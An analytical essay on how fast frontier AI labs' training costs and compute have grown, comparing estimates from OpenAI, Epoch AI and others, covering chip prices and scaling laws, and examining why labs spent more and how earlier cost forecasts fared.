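Estimates of how fast AI labs' spending on training has grown range from about 1.9x to 4x per year. Over five years, the lowest rate would multiply a budget by about 25 and the highest by about 1,000. Most of the gap arises because some analysts counted the price of the largest cluster, others the cost of one final training run, and others everything a lab pays for computing.

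### The 2018 trend, and the claim that it had ended

*AI and Compute*, which OpenAI published in May 2018, measured training compute rather than money. OpenAI's staff counted the arithmetic operations directly when a research paper gave enough detail. Otherwise they multiplied the number of GPUs by the length of the run and the chips' speed, which they usually assumed was a third of the peak. The two methods gave results within 10% of each other for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012.

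From AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in 2017, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold. It doubled every 3.4 months, or roughly tenfold a year, compared with about every two years before 2012. OpenAI attributed most of this growth to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

OpenAI believed the hardware for the largest training runs of 2018 cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy. AlexNet's developers had used two gaming cards that sold for about $500 each. The price of the hardware used for the largest run had therefore grown by a factor of roughly four to six each year since AlexNet.

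The 2021 forum post *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* argued that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI described it. It estimated that the compute used in the largest run had less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. To stay on the trend, a lab would have needed a run about 100 times as large as GPT-3's, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

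Readers questioned some of the inputs. One pointed to an earlier estimate of 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, which would have kept growth roughly on trend. The author replied that this estimate was calculated as if 600 versions of the program had each trained for the full 14 days. Another reader then found that the author's own figure was about three times too high, because the author had confused TPU chips with the boards that carry several of them. Correcting this made the slowdown look slightly worse.

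Both arguments depend heavily on AlphaGo Zero, since OpenAI's trend ended with it and the 2021 comparison began near it. Epoch AI excludes the AlphaGo programs from its own trend because most of their compute went into simulating games. Including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. Estimates of AlphaGo Zero's compute also differ by a factor of more than 200. OpenAI's multiple implies about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, while Epoch AI now lists 6.5 × 10²⁰, presumably because it leaves out the simulated games.

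Excluding AlphaGo Zero, growth still slowed, but less sharply. By OpenAI's figures, Google's 2016 translation system took about 14,600 times as much compute as AlexNet, which is elevenfold growth a year, although that estimate includes a rough correction for the amount of data. Compute then grew about threefold a year from the translation system to GPT-3 in 2020, and about 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that growth slowed because runs above about 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters and better hardware.

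The 2021 post was right that tenfold annual growth in compute had ended. If it had continued, a model released in March 2023 would have used nearly 4,000 times as much compute as GPT-4. The cost would have been prohibitive. A dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing each year, so tenfold growth in compute means sevenfold growth in cost. At that rate, the cost of a training cluster would have risen from $5 million in 2018 to $12 billion in 2022, when OpenAI trained GPT-4 on hardware that cost an estimated $800 million.

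### Measuring cost directly

Cottier and colleagues estimated how fast cost itself grew. They started with a database of 796 notable machine-learning models and selected the 276 that had a compute estimate and came out between October 2015 and December 2023. Of these, they kept the 45 that were among the ten most compute-intensive models when they were released. They also collected 142 hardware prices, 52 for purchase and 90 for rental.

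Their main method estimates the amortized cost of the final training run. For example, their figure of $30,600 for an A100 starts from a 2020 chip price of $15,000. A complete server cost 1.66 times as much as its eight GPUs, and networking added 23% to the server cost.

Their second method multiplies chip-hours by a rental price from the cloud provider the lab most likely used. They chose the price for a three-year commitment, even for shorter runs, because it was closest to the discounted quotes providers gave them. The third method estimates the full cost of developing a model, including experiments and staff. It requires a list of the model's contributors, so they applied it to only four models: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

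| Measure | Models | Growth per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized cost of final run | 45 | 2.4 times | 2.0 to 3.1 |
| Amortized cost, excluding models trained on TPUs | 23 | 2.9 times | 2.3 to 3.8 |
| Rental cost of final run | 40 | 2.6 times | 2.1 to 3.2 |
| Acquisition cost of hardware | 40 | 2.5 times | 2.0 to 3.0 |

People who cite the study give different intervals for its estimate of 2.4-fold annual growth because the abstract gives a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1, while the conclusion gives a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The two are consistent, since a lower confidence level gives a narrower interval. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a summary for general readers, says that costs grew by a factor of two to three each year.

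The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the estimated cost of any one model. If every cost estimate were too high by the same proportion, the growth rate would be unaffected. Cottier and colleagues tested this by changing the assumed rate at which hardware loses value. The average cost estimate moved by 10% to 15%, while the growth rate hardly changed.

An error that affects only some models can change the estimated growth rate, and the most obvious possible source is the cost of TPUs. AlphaGo Zero, which was expensive for 2017, and Gemini Ultra, which was cheap for 2023, were both trained on TPUs, and both make growth look slower. Without the TPU models, the rate rises to 2.9, but that calculation omits Google, one of the biggest spenders.

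Accelerators made up 44% of the average final training run's amortized cost, the rest of the server 29%, networking about 18% and energy 9%. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail, research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total development cost and energy for only 2% to 6%. Much of the staff cost was company shares, and excluding them lowers the staff portion to between about a fifth and a third.

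### Why Epoch AI's newer estimate is higher

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, puts the growth of training costs at a factor of 3.5 a year. Another Epoch AI page still gives the older figure of 2.4. Over five years, costs would multiply by about 80 at the older rate and 525 at the newer one.

Epoch AI does not explain the 3.5 on the dashboard, but it may have divided the growth in training compute by the growth in compute per dollar, which are both also listed there. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The computing that a dollar buys has grown about 1.4-fold a year over the long run, and 1.49-fold since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.43, which is between those two rates, gives 3.5.

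If that is the method, the newer figure is higher partly because it starts in 2020 and covers only language models. The older one includes the game-playing programs of 2017 to 2019, which were expensive for their time. Using an average price for computing would also leave out Google's savings on TPUs, which lower the older figure.

Epoch AI's cost estimates for individual models give different growth rates depending on the starting model. The most expensive model on its list is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at $500 million. Costs grew 2.4 times a year from AlphaGo Zero, which cost $600,000 in 2017, to Grok 4. The rate is also 2.4 when measured from OpenAI's $4 million Dota system of 2019, but 2.9 when measured from GPT-3, which cost $2 million in 2020.

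Missing data makes the recent trend uncertain. Our World in Data notes that about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. The highest estimate as of December 2026 is 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is less than twice the estimate for Grok 4, which came out 14 months earlier, so the record has recently grown much more slowly than fivefold a year. Final training runs may have stopped growing so fast, or the largest runs may be among those without a figure.

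At the low end of the range, Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.9 a year. That rate doesn't account for the length of training runs, which also affects their amortized cost. Epoch AI estimates that runs have grown longer by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5 a year. Multiplying the two rates implies that the cost of a run grew by a factor of 2.7 to 2.9 a year, which is between Epoch AI's two figures for cost growth.

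### How fast single labs' bills grew

OpenAI's cloud bill was nearly $8 million in 2017, and Microsoft charged the company $10.59 billion for research in 2025. That is a 1,340-fold increase in eight years, or growth of about 2.5 times a year.

The two figures cover slightly different things. The 2017 figure is OpenAI's entire cloud computing bill, probably reduced by discounts. The 2025 figure covers only one supplier and may include charges for things other than computing. Over eight years, these differences have little effect on the growth rate. OpenAI's research compute probably cost between $8 billion and $13 billion in 2025, which means spending grew by a factor of 2.4 to 2.5 a year. Doubling the 2017 figure to allow for discounts lowers that factor to about 2.3.

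Growth was slower than average in the middle of the period. OpenAI's cloud spending grew by a factor of 3.6 a year from 2016 to 2018, 1.9 a year from 2018 to 2022, and 2.9 a year from 2022 to 2025. The 2022 figure is the company's projection of $416 million for computing and data. It includes the cost of serving users, which the 2025 research charges should not, so research spending probably accelerated more sharply than these rates suggest.

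Anthropic started later than OpenAI, but its compute spending grew faster. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the annual growth at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, about $2.4 billion in 2024 and $7.33 billion in 2025, so its spending grew more than fivefold in 2024 and threefold in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion, almost five times as much as a year earlier. These totals include inference, so part of the growth came from serving more customers.

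### More chips, longer runs and higher prices

The cost and compute of a training run grow with the number of accelerators and the length of the run. Cost also depends on the price of each accelerator, and compute on its speed. Epoch AI measured how fast the number of accelerators, their speed and the length of runs had grown for frontier models since 2018.

The factors multiply, so comparing their shares of the total growth requires logarithms. The price row in the table below uses the purchase prices of Nvidia's V100 in 2018 and its GB200 in 2025.

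| Factor | Growth per year | Share of growth in compute | Share of growth in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of accelerators | 1.69 times | 41% | 47% |
| Length of run | 1.53 times | 33% | 38% |
| Speed of each accelerator | 1.41 times | 27% | – |
| Price of each accelerator | 1.18 times | – | 15% |

Together, the three cost factors imply that the cost of a run grew about 3.1 times a year, which is between Epoch AI's older and newer estimates. The number of chips is the largest factor, accounting for slightly less than half of that growth. The purchase price of a cluster does not depend on the length of the run, and the other two factors imply that it grew about 2.0 times a year (1.69 × 1.18), close to the 1.9 that Pilz and colleagues measured. The number of chips accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in purchase price.

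Epoch AI's estimates are less exact than the table suggests. The number of chips could plausibly have grown by a factor of 1.5 to 1.9 a year. It also accounted for more of the growth in compute among the largest runs, at 48% when Epoch AI analysed only the top five models at any time instead of the top ten. Labs also got slightly better at keeping their chips busy, but Epoch AI had data on this for only 22 models and left it out of the calculation.

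Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* compares a Google project that used 800 GPUs in 2016 with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 in 2024. Between the two, the number of GPUs grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year. Using the central estimate of 63,000 GPUs for GPT-4.5 instead of the Llama figure would raise that factor to 1.7.

Training runs have become much longer since July 2017, when Sutskever argued that breakthroughs came from models that took seven to ten days to train. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B for about 78 days, and OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 for about four months. A longer run lets a lab train a larger model without buying more chips, but the lab cannot use those chips for anything else during the run.

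Labs can increase compute by training for longer, but only up to a point. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a lab would do better to start later with better chips and methods. Training runs for frontier language models were on course to reach that length in about 2027. After that, labs would have to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

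The table shows how the cost per operation changed across OpenAI's models, based on the rental estimates for their final runs. It assumes the middle speed for GPT-3 and 40% utilisation for GPT-4.5. One H100 at that utilisation takes about 42 minutes to perform 10¹⁸ FLOP.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | V100 | A100 | H100 |
| Accelerator-hours | 3.1 million | 53 million | 185 million |
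| Price per accelerator-hour | $1.50 | $1.29 | $2.12 |
| Rental cost | $4.6 million | $69 million | $390 million |
| Cost of 10¹⁸ FLOP | $15 | $3.30 | $1.50 |

From GPT-3 to GPT-4.5, the rental cost of a training run rose about 85-fold, mostly because accelerator-hours increased 60-fold. The hourly price rose by only about 40%, and each hour provided much more computing, so the cost per operation fell by about 90%. DeepSeek's V3 cost about $1.70 per 10¹⁸ FLOP at the rental price DeepSeek assumed, slightly more than the estimate for GPT-4.5, so DeepSeek's savings came from using fewer operations.

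### Nvidia's chips from the V100 to Blackwell

Nvidia has raised its prices with every generation, but its chips' speed has risen faster. The V100, A100 and H100 prices in the table come from Cottier and colleagues and from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The prices of the GB200 and GB300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, are calculated from Epoch AI's figures for each chip's performance per dollar relative to the H100. All prices are for the accelerator without the rest of the server, and the speeds are peaks for 16-bit arithmetic.

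| Accelerator | Price | Trillion operations per second | Price per trillion operations per second | Large clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | $11,500 (2018) | 125 | $92 | 10,000 (Microsoft for OpenAI, 2020) |
| A100 | $15,000 (2020) | 312 | $48 | 16,000 (Meta, 2023); about 26,000 (GPT-4) |
| H100 | $34,000 (2022) | 989 | $34 | 24,576 (Meta, 2024); 100,000 (xAI, 2024) |
| GB200 | about $37,000 (2025) | 2,500 | $15 | 110,000 (xAI, 2025) |
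| GB300 | about $42,000 (2025) | 2,500 | $17 | – |

If the cluster that Microsoft built for OpenAI in 2020 used V100s, its GPUs would have cost about $115 million at the prices above. The GB200s in the first stage of xAI's Colossus 2, built in 2025, would have cost about $4.1 billion, or 36 times as much. xAI had 11 times as many chips, and each cost 3.2 times as much, so the number of chips explains two-thirds of the increase on a logarithmic scale. The newer cluster's peak speed was 220 times as high, so the cost per unit of peak speed fell by more than 80%.

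A chip's price changes after launch. Cottier and colleagues found that the A100 had fallen from $15,000 to $12,500 by 2022. Epoch AI puts the typical price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. Even at $26,000, an H100 cost almost twice as much as a GB200 per unit of 16-bit speed.

Some comparisons show much larger gains because they also count a change in number format. Epoch AI reports that an H100 cost six times as much as a P100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2016, but did 17 times as much computation per dollar. That figure is consistent with comparing 8-bit arithmetic on the H100 with 16-bit arithmetic on the P100. With 16-bit arithmetic on both chips, the gain is about ninefold. Labs benefit from the larger gain only if they can train in 8-bit arithmetic without making the model worse, as DeepSeek did with V3.

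The choice of format also affects how the Blackwell chips compare. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 4-bit speeds of 9,000 trillion operations per second for the B200 and 13,500 for the B300, which are close relatives of the GB200 and GB300. But in 16-bit arithmetic, the GB300 is no faster than the GB200. Epoch AI rates the GB300 as better value because it uses each chip's speed in its fastest format. For a lab training in 16-bit arithmetic, the GB200 was cheaper per operation.

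Performance per dollar, averaged over all AI chips sold and adjusted for inflation, rose 49% a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went on H100s and similar chips, and then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. A lab that built its cluster in early 2024 therefore paid much more for the same amount of computing than one that waited 18 months.

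Total spending on AI chips rose faster than their performance per dollar. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $3.8 billion in early 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a 16-fold increase. Blackwell chips accounted for nearly four-fifths of the $60 billion, and the H100 and its successor, the H200, for about 1%. The figures cover worldwide sales for every purpose, including inference and recommendation systems, so they indicate how fast the supply of chips grew rather than how much labs spent on training.

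Google and Amazon get more computing for their money than buyers of Nvidia chips. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times as much peak performance per dollar as an H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 offered 4.4 times as much. Epoch AI based these figures on what Google and Amazon pay their suppliers and on the market price of Nvidia's chips, so a customer renting TPUs from Google would get a smaller advantage.

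### The five largest labs in late 2025

By December 2025, the five labs with the most computing power were using the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s combined, according to central estimates by Epoch AI. The estimates include chips used for both research and inference, whether or not the labs owned them.

| Lab | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
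| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Microsoft and other cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Amazon, Google and other cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | xAI |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips to H100 equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100, so one of Google's TPU v7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. Real performance also depends on memory, networking and software, so two labs with the same total could get different amounts of work done.

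Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's computing capacity from its power capacity. It assumes that each addition contained the mix of chips Nvidia had sold several months earlier, weighted by the electricity each type uses. On that basis, OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 17 times as many two years later, while its power capacity rose 9.5-fold. The difference implies that computing per watt improved by 34% a year, the same rate that Pilz and colleagues found for AI supercomputers.

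OpenAI may have been slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, but their intervals overlap so much that the order could easily be the reverse. Epoch AI considers Anthropic almost certainly well behind OpenAI, even though the two labs' intervals overlap. xAI has the narrowest interval because Epoch AI can track its data centres directly.

Buying this much hardware would have cost far more than any of these labs spent on computing in 2025. xAI's newest hardware cost $33,000 per H100-equivalent, including the building and power supply. At that price, OpenAI's share would have cost about $58 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the initial cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, which gives $72 billion for OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts. OpenAI rents its capacity, and spent about $16 billion to $17 billion on computing in 2025. That was less than a full year's rent on the capacity,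 because much of it arrived during the year.

At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about two-thirds as much computing power as OpenAI, though it had spent less than half as much over the year. This is partly because Anthropic's spending rose steeply towards the end of the year. Anthropic also relied heavily on Google's and Amazon's chips, and may have paid less per operation if those companies passed on part of their savings.

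## Why labs became willing to spend more

Computing became much cheaper per operation between 2016 and 2025, so a lab could have trained better models every year on a steady budget. OpenAI's spending instead rose from a cloud bill of $2.3 million to roughly $10 billion on research compute. The usual explanations are that scaling laws made the results of larger training runs predictable, that labs feared falling behind one another, that ChatGPT brought in revenue, that labs could also use training chips to serve customers, and that cloud companies and chipmakers financed their own buyers. These causes took effect at different times, and some came too late to explain the earliest decisions.

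### What ten times the compute buys

A scaling law is a formula that relates the size of a training run to the model's loss, or prediction error. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a paper mostly from OpenAI, found that loss L falls with training compute C as

L = (C₀/C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant and the developer picks the best model size for each budget. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a reduction of 11%. The pattern held while compute grew by a factor of 100 million.

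At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by limited model size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt the data from a published graph and found that DeepMind's fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected constants are E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366.

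The table applies those constants to Chinchilla, the model DeepMind trained to test its law, and to three larger runs. Each larger run uses ten times the compute of the one before, with parameters and tokens growing by about the same factor. Costs are calculated at $1.50 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, the estimate for GPT-4.5.

| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
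| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 | $0.9 million |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 | $9 million |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 | $88 million |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.046 | 1.863 | $880 million |

Increasing compute tenfold removes about a third of the avoidable loss. The first tenfold increase costs an extra $8 million and lowers the loss by 0.053. The third costs an extra $790 million and lowers it by 0.023, so each unit of improvement costs more than 200 times as much as in the first.

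The lower rows are also extrapolations, since the largest models in DeepMind's experiments had about 16 billion parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, treats scaling laws as local fits that may not hold outside the range of the data. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of the floor at 0.03, so we can't tell from this formula how close the largest model would be to the floor.

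A scaling law lets a lab test its plans on small, inexpensive training runs before it pays for a large one. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a developer can usually afford to train a very large model only once. In one set of experiments, they used at most 3 × 10²¹ FLOP per run, less than 1/190 of the compute used to train DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. From these and other small runs, they predicted that Gopher was far too large for the amount of compute used to train it. Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times the data with the same compute, scored 67.6% on a broad exam-style test, against Gopher's 60.0%. The scaling law's corrected constants imply that DeepMind could have matched Gopher's loss with about 43% of the compute it used.

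The 2020 scaling law had encouraged labs to train models that were too large on too little data. For a tenfold increase in compute, it recommended making the model 5.5 times as large but using only 1.8 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links this advice to the size of GPT-3. DeepMind estimated that a model of that size needs 3.7 trillion tokens and 3.85 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 12 times what OpenAI used. The 2022 law therefore showed that labs had wasted compute and that training a large model properly would cost more.

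An executive could use the formulas to estimate that $88 million would probably train a model with a loss of 1.886. But neither formula relates loss to revenue, so the executive still had to guess what customers would pay for that model.

### Which causes came first

| Decision | Date | Published scaling laws | Revenue from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever asks for 5,000 GPUs | July 2017 | None | None |
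| Microsoft invests its first $1 billion in OpenAI | July 2019 | None | None in 2018 |
| OpenAI begins GPT-4's final run | Spring 2022 | 2020 law, and 2022 law just out | Under $30 million projected for the year |
| Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion more | January 2023 | Both | Under $30 million projected for 2022 |
| Anthropic spends $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure | 2025 | Both | $4.59 billion |

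The scaling laws were published in 2020, too late to explain the decisions of 2017 and 2019. OpenAI's staff may have known the results earlier, since Dario Amodei co-wrote the paper while working there, but Sutskever had used the Dota results to argue for larger experiments well before publication. Budgets also didn't jump immediately afterward, and OpenAI's spending grew more slowly between 2018 and 2022 than in the years before or after. The laws more plausibly influenced how large an increase in compute a lab would risk at once, such as OpenAI's 68-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4, than whether it raised its budget at all.

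Evidence of rivalry appears throughout. In private emails, Musk in 2015 and Microsoft's Kevin Scott in 2019 both cited Google as a reason to spend. Zuckerberg's promise of the most compute per researcher is weaker evidence because it was also a recruiting pitch. Executives also had to believe that more compute would produce a better model, because fear of a competitor alone does not explain why they spent the money on chips instead of salaries or advertising. Early experiments, and then the scaling laws, gave them reason to believe it.

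OpenAI's revenue did not cover its research and development, which cost 2.1 times its revenue in 2024 and 1.5 times in 2025. Expected revenue mattered more, because it helped labs attract investors. Fortune reports that in August 2025 Anthropic told investors it could bring in as much as $26 billion in 2026 and $70 billion in 2028. It raised $13 billion the next month. Anthropic went on to take in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, more than half of its forecast for the year. But xAI spent heavily without comparable sales, so a lab did not need a successful product to build a large cluster.

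Buying chips for training was less risky because labs could also use them for inference. OpenAI made this point in 2018, arguing that companies already used more neural-network computing to serve users than to train models, and could therefore afford, or repurpose, much larger fleets for training. If the invented lab with the $450 million cluster had a 90-day run fail, it would lose about $30 million of hardware life and electricity, provided it could still put the chips to work. xAI's rental of Colossus to Anthropic shows that a lab can find a use for its chips even after buying too many. This protection would be weakest in a general slump, when many owners would be trying to rent out chips at once.

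Serving users also gives a lab a reason to train each model for longer. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a model uses about two FLOP per parameter for each token when serving users, compared with six in training. With the corrected scaling-law constants, a model with half of Chinchilla's parameters would need 3.6 trillion training tokens instead of 1.4 trillion to reach the same loss. Training it would take 30% more compute, but each answer would take half as much, and the savings would offset the extra training compute after the lab had served about 2.5 trillion tokens. A lab that expects many users should therefore spend more on training than the scaling law alone would suggest.

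Investors who also sold computing made the larger budgets possible. Microsoft could back OpenAI more cheaply than an ordinary investor could because Azure credits cost it less than their face value. Amazon and Google later made similar investments in Anthropic. In 2019, OpenAI had no other prospect of funding on that scale. But Microsoft invested partly because it had fallen behind Google, so it is hard to treat funding from suppliers and rivalry as separate causes.

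Nobody can say how much each cause contributed to the $10 billion investment of January 2023. The talks began before ChatGPT's release, so the release can't have prompted them, though it may have affected the final amount. Later the causes reinforced one another, because earlier spending produced models that brought in revenue, and that revenue helped the labs raise money for the next models.

### Forecasts that cost would end the trend

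Several forecasters expected training costs to outgrow what labs could spend. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) started from OpenAI's finding that the largest runs were growing about tenfold a year. Computing was getting ten times cheaper only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including preliminary runs, and set the ceiling on private spending at $20 billion, roughly what Amazon and Google each spent on research and development in a year. Costs would reach that ceiling in 3.5 to 4.5 years, between early 2022 and early 2023. A government willing to spend 1% of American GDP, or $200 billion, could sustain the trend for five or six years, and a thousandfold improvement from specialised chips would add three or four more.

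Carey called these dates upper bounds, and the trend did end before them, with spending still far below the ceiling. GPT-4, which finished training within Carey's window for private companies, cost an estimated $40 million amortized, or $69 million at the rental price OpenAI later paid. Carey also cited a bolder forecast from Greg Brockman, who had told a congressional hearing to expect the trend to continue for five more years. Five years of tenfold annual growth would have multiplied compute by 100,000. GPT-4 used about 140 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, based on OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero.

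The ceilings could also rise. *On AI and Compute*, a forum response written in 2019, suggested that companies might hold their research budgets roughly constant, although it noted that Amazon and Google were already raising theirs. By 2025 OpenAI alone was spending $19.18 billion on research and development, close to the annual budgets Carey had used for two of the world's richest companies. The historical comparisons were also imprecise. Carey's 1% compared the three-year cost of the Manhattan Project with a single year's GDP, while Epoch AI puts the project's peak at 0.4% of GDP, or $122 billion today. Alphabet's capital expenditure plan for 2026 is larger than that, though it covers much besides AI training. With costs rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, a ceiling 2.5 times too high would have delayed Carey's dates for the end of the trend by only five to seven months.

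Lohn and Musser (2022) made a similar argument in *AI and Compute*, written for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They used Google's advertised rates for renting TPUs to estimate the cost of keeping up with OpenAI's trend. A model on the trend would have cost $450 million at the end of 2021. In May 2023 the cost would have passed that of the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion), and in June 2026 it would have passed American GDP. If computing per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would still pass GDP in May 2027. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years and perhaps already had, because GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute the trend implied.

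Lohn and Musser were right that tenfold growth could not continue. They also expected a shortage of chips and the difficulty of coordinating so many of them to limit growth, and thought coordination was arguably the main obstacle. The largest recent model they described had used 4,480 GPUs. Two years later, OpenAI used perhaps 63,000 for GPT-4.5, so engineers overcame the coordination problem faster than Lohn and Musser had suggested. They had advised governments to rely more on talent and efficient algorithms than on outspending rivals on compute, but after 2022 labs pursued both better algorithms and much larger budgets.

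Their estimate for one model was more accurate than their account of the trend. They calculated that a hypothetical GPT-4 with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 would take at least 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and about $200 million to train. Epoch AI estimates that the real GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and estimates of the cost of renting the compute range from $69 million to $182 million.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, assumed in 2020 that labs would keep spending more for decades. Hadshar sets out the reasoning in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Cotra expected a final training run to cost $20 million by the end of 2020, $80 million by the end of 2021 and $1 billion by 2025. After that, spending would double about every two years to reach $100 billion in 2040, then level off at around 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Cotra based the $100 billion on what a company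 could raise. The biggest technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and might borrow another $100 billion to $500 billion against their market value, but a whole project might cost two to ten times as much as its final run.

Cotra's original forecast of a billion-dollar run by 2025 turned out to be close, although the figures for earlier years were too high, or at least too early. Renting the compute for GPT-3 would have cost $4 million to $12 million, and GPT-4, in the $80 million range, did not come until August 2022. That year Cotra thought a billion-dollar run by 2025 had become less likely because technology shares had fallen. Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost an estimated $500 million amortized. Renting H100s at $2 an hour for a run of its size would have cost at least $660 million.

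A group of superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, did much worse in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. GPT-4 had cost more than that and had finished training before the tournament closed, but OpenAI had not announced it. Many of the forecasters started from published costs of about $10 million and added a modest amount. One team misread Carey's post as a reason to expect low spending. Carey had shown only that tenfold growth could not last, and costs that doubled every year would still have passed $35 million by 2024. Others took the Chinchilla result to mean that labs would run short of text and train smaller, cheaper models. Labs found enough data to train larger ones, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on more than ten times as many tokens as Chinchilla.

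### Amodei's billion-dollar models

According to The Decoder, Dario Amodei said in April 2024 that current models cost around $100 million to train, give or take a factor of two or three, and that models due later that year or in early 2025 were closer to $1 billion. He added that the cost could soon reach $10 billion. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway*, he told a podcast that summer that models costing $10 billion or even $100 billion might arrive in 2025, 2026 or perhaps 2027.

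In the third forecast, late in the year, Amodei guessed that most leading companies were "operating in roughly $1 billion scale", according to Data Center Dynamics. He expected them to reach a few billion in 2025 and perhaps more than $10 billion in 2026, and to aim to build $100 billion clusters by 2027. This forecast is vaguer than the earlier ones because "scale" could mean the cost of a run, a year's budget or the price of a cluster. It is accurate for some of these and far off for others.

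| Year | Amodei's late-2024 forecast | Costliest single run, by estimate | Research compute in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $1 billion | $390 million to rent (GPT-4.5) | $5 billion (OpenAI) |
| 2025 | A few billion | $500 million amortized (Grok 4) | $8–13 billion (OpenAI), $4.1–4.6 billion (Anthropic) |
| 2026 | Perhaps above $10 billion | About $1.3 billion to rent (GPT-6 Astra) | $32 billion (OpenAI's forecast for training) |

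The cost estimate for GPT-6 Astra is based on its estimated FLOP and assumes H100s running at 40% of peak for $2 an hour, so the run could have cost less on newer chips. Single runs probably didn't reach $1 billion until 2026, and no public estimate is close to $10 billion. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year probably cost far less. Labs may have larger undisclosed runs, but to reach $10 billion these would have to be several times as large as any in the public estimates.

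Yearly budgets fit Amodei's forecast much better. In 2025, OpenAI's budget exceeded the forecast range and Anthropic's was within it. Cluster costs fall in between. Colossus 1 had cost an estimated $12.9 billion to build by July 2025. At Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt, a $100 billion cluster would need 2.3 gigawatts, more than OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025.

Amodei knew what Anthropic and its rivals were planning, so these statements were better informed than an outsider's guess. But Anthropic was also raising money, and investors who expect models to cost ten billion dollars have a reason to invest more. The public forecast may also have helped cause the spending it described by encouraging competitors to match it.

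### Whether the spending was excessive

An order for chips normally shows that the buyer expects to earn more from them than they cost. When the supplier provides the money, the order also reflects the supplier's optimism. Nvidia's promised investment in OpenAI is the clearest case. If OpenAI's sales disappointed, Nvidia could lose both a customer and much of the value of its investment. Fortune described anxiety about an AI bubble in late 2025.

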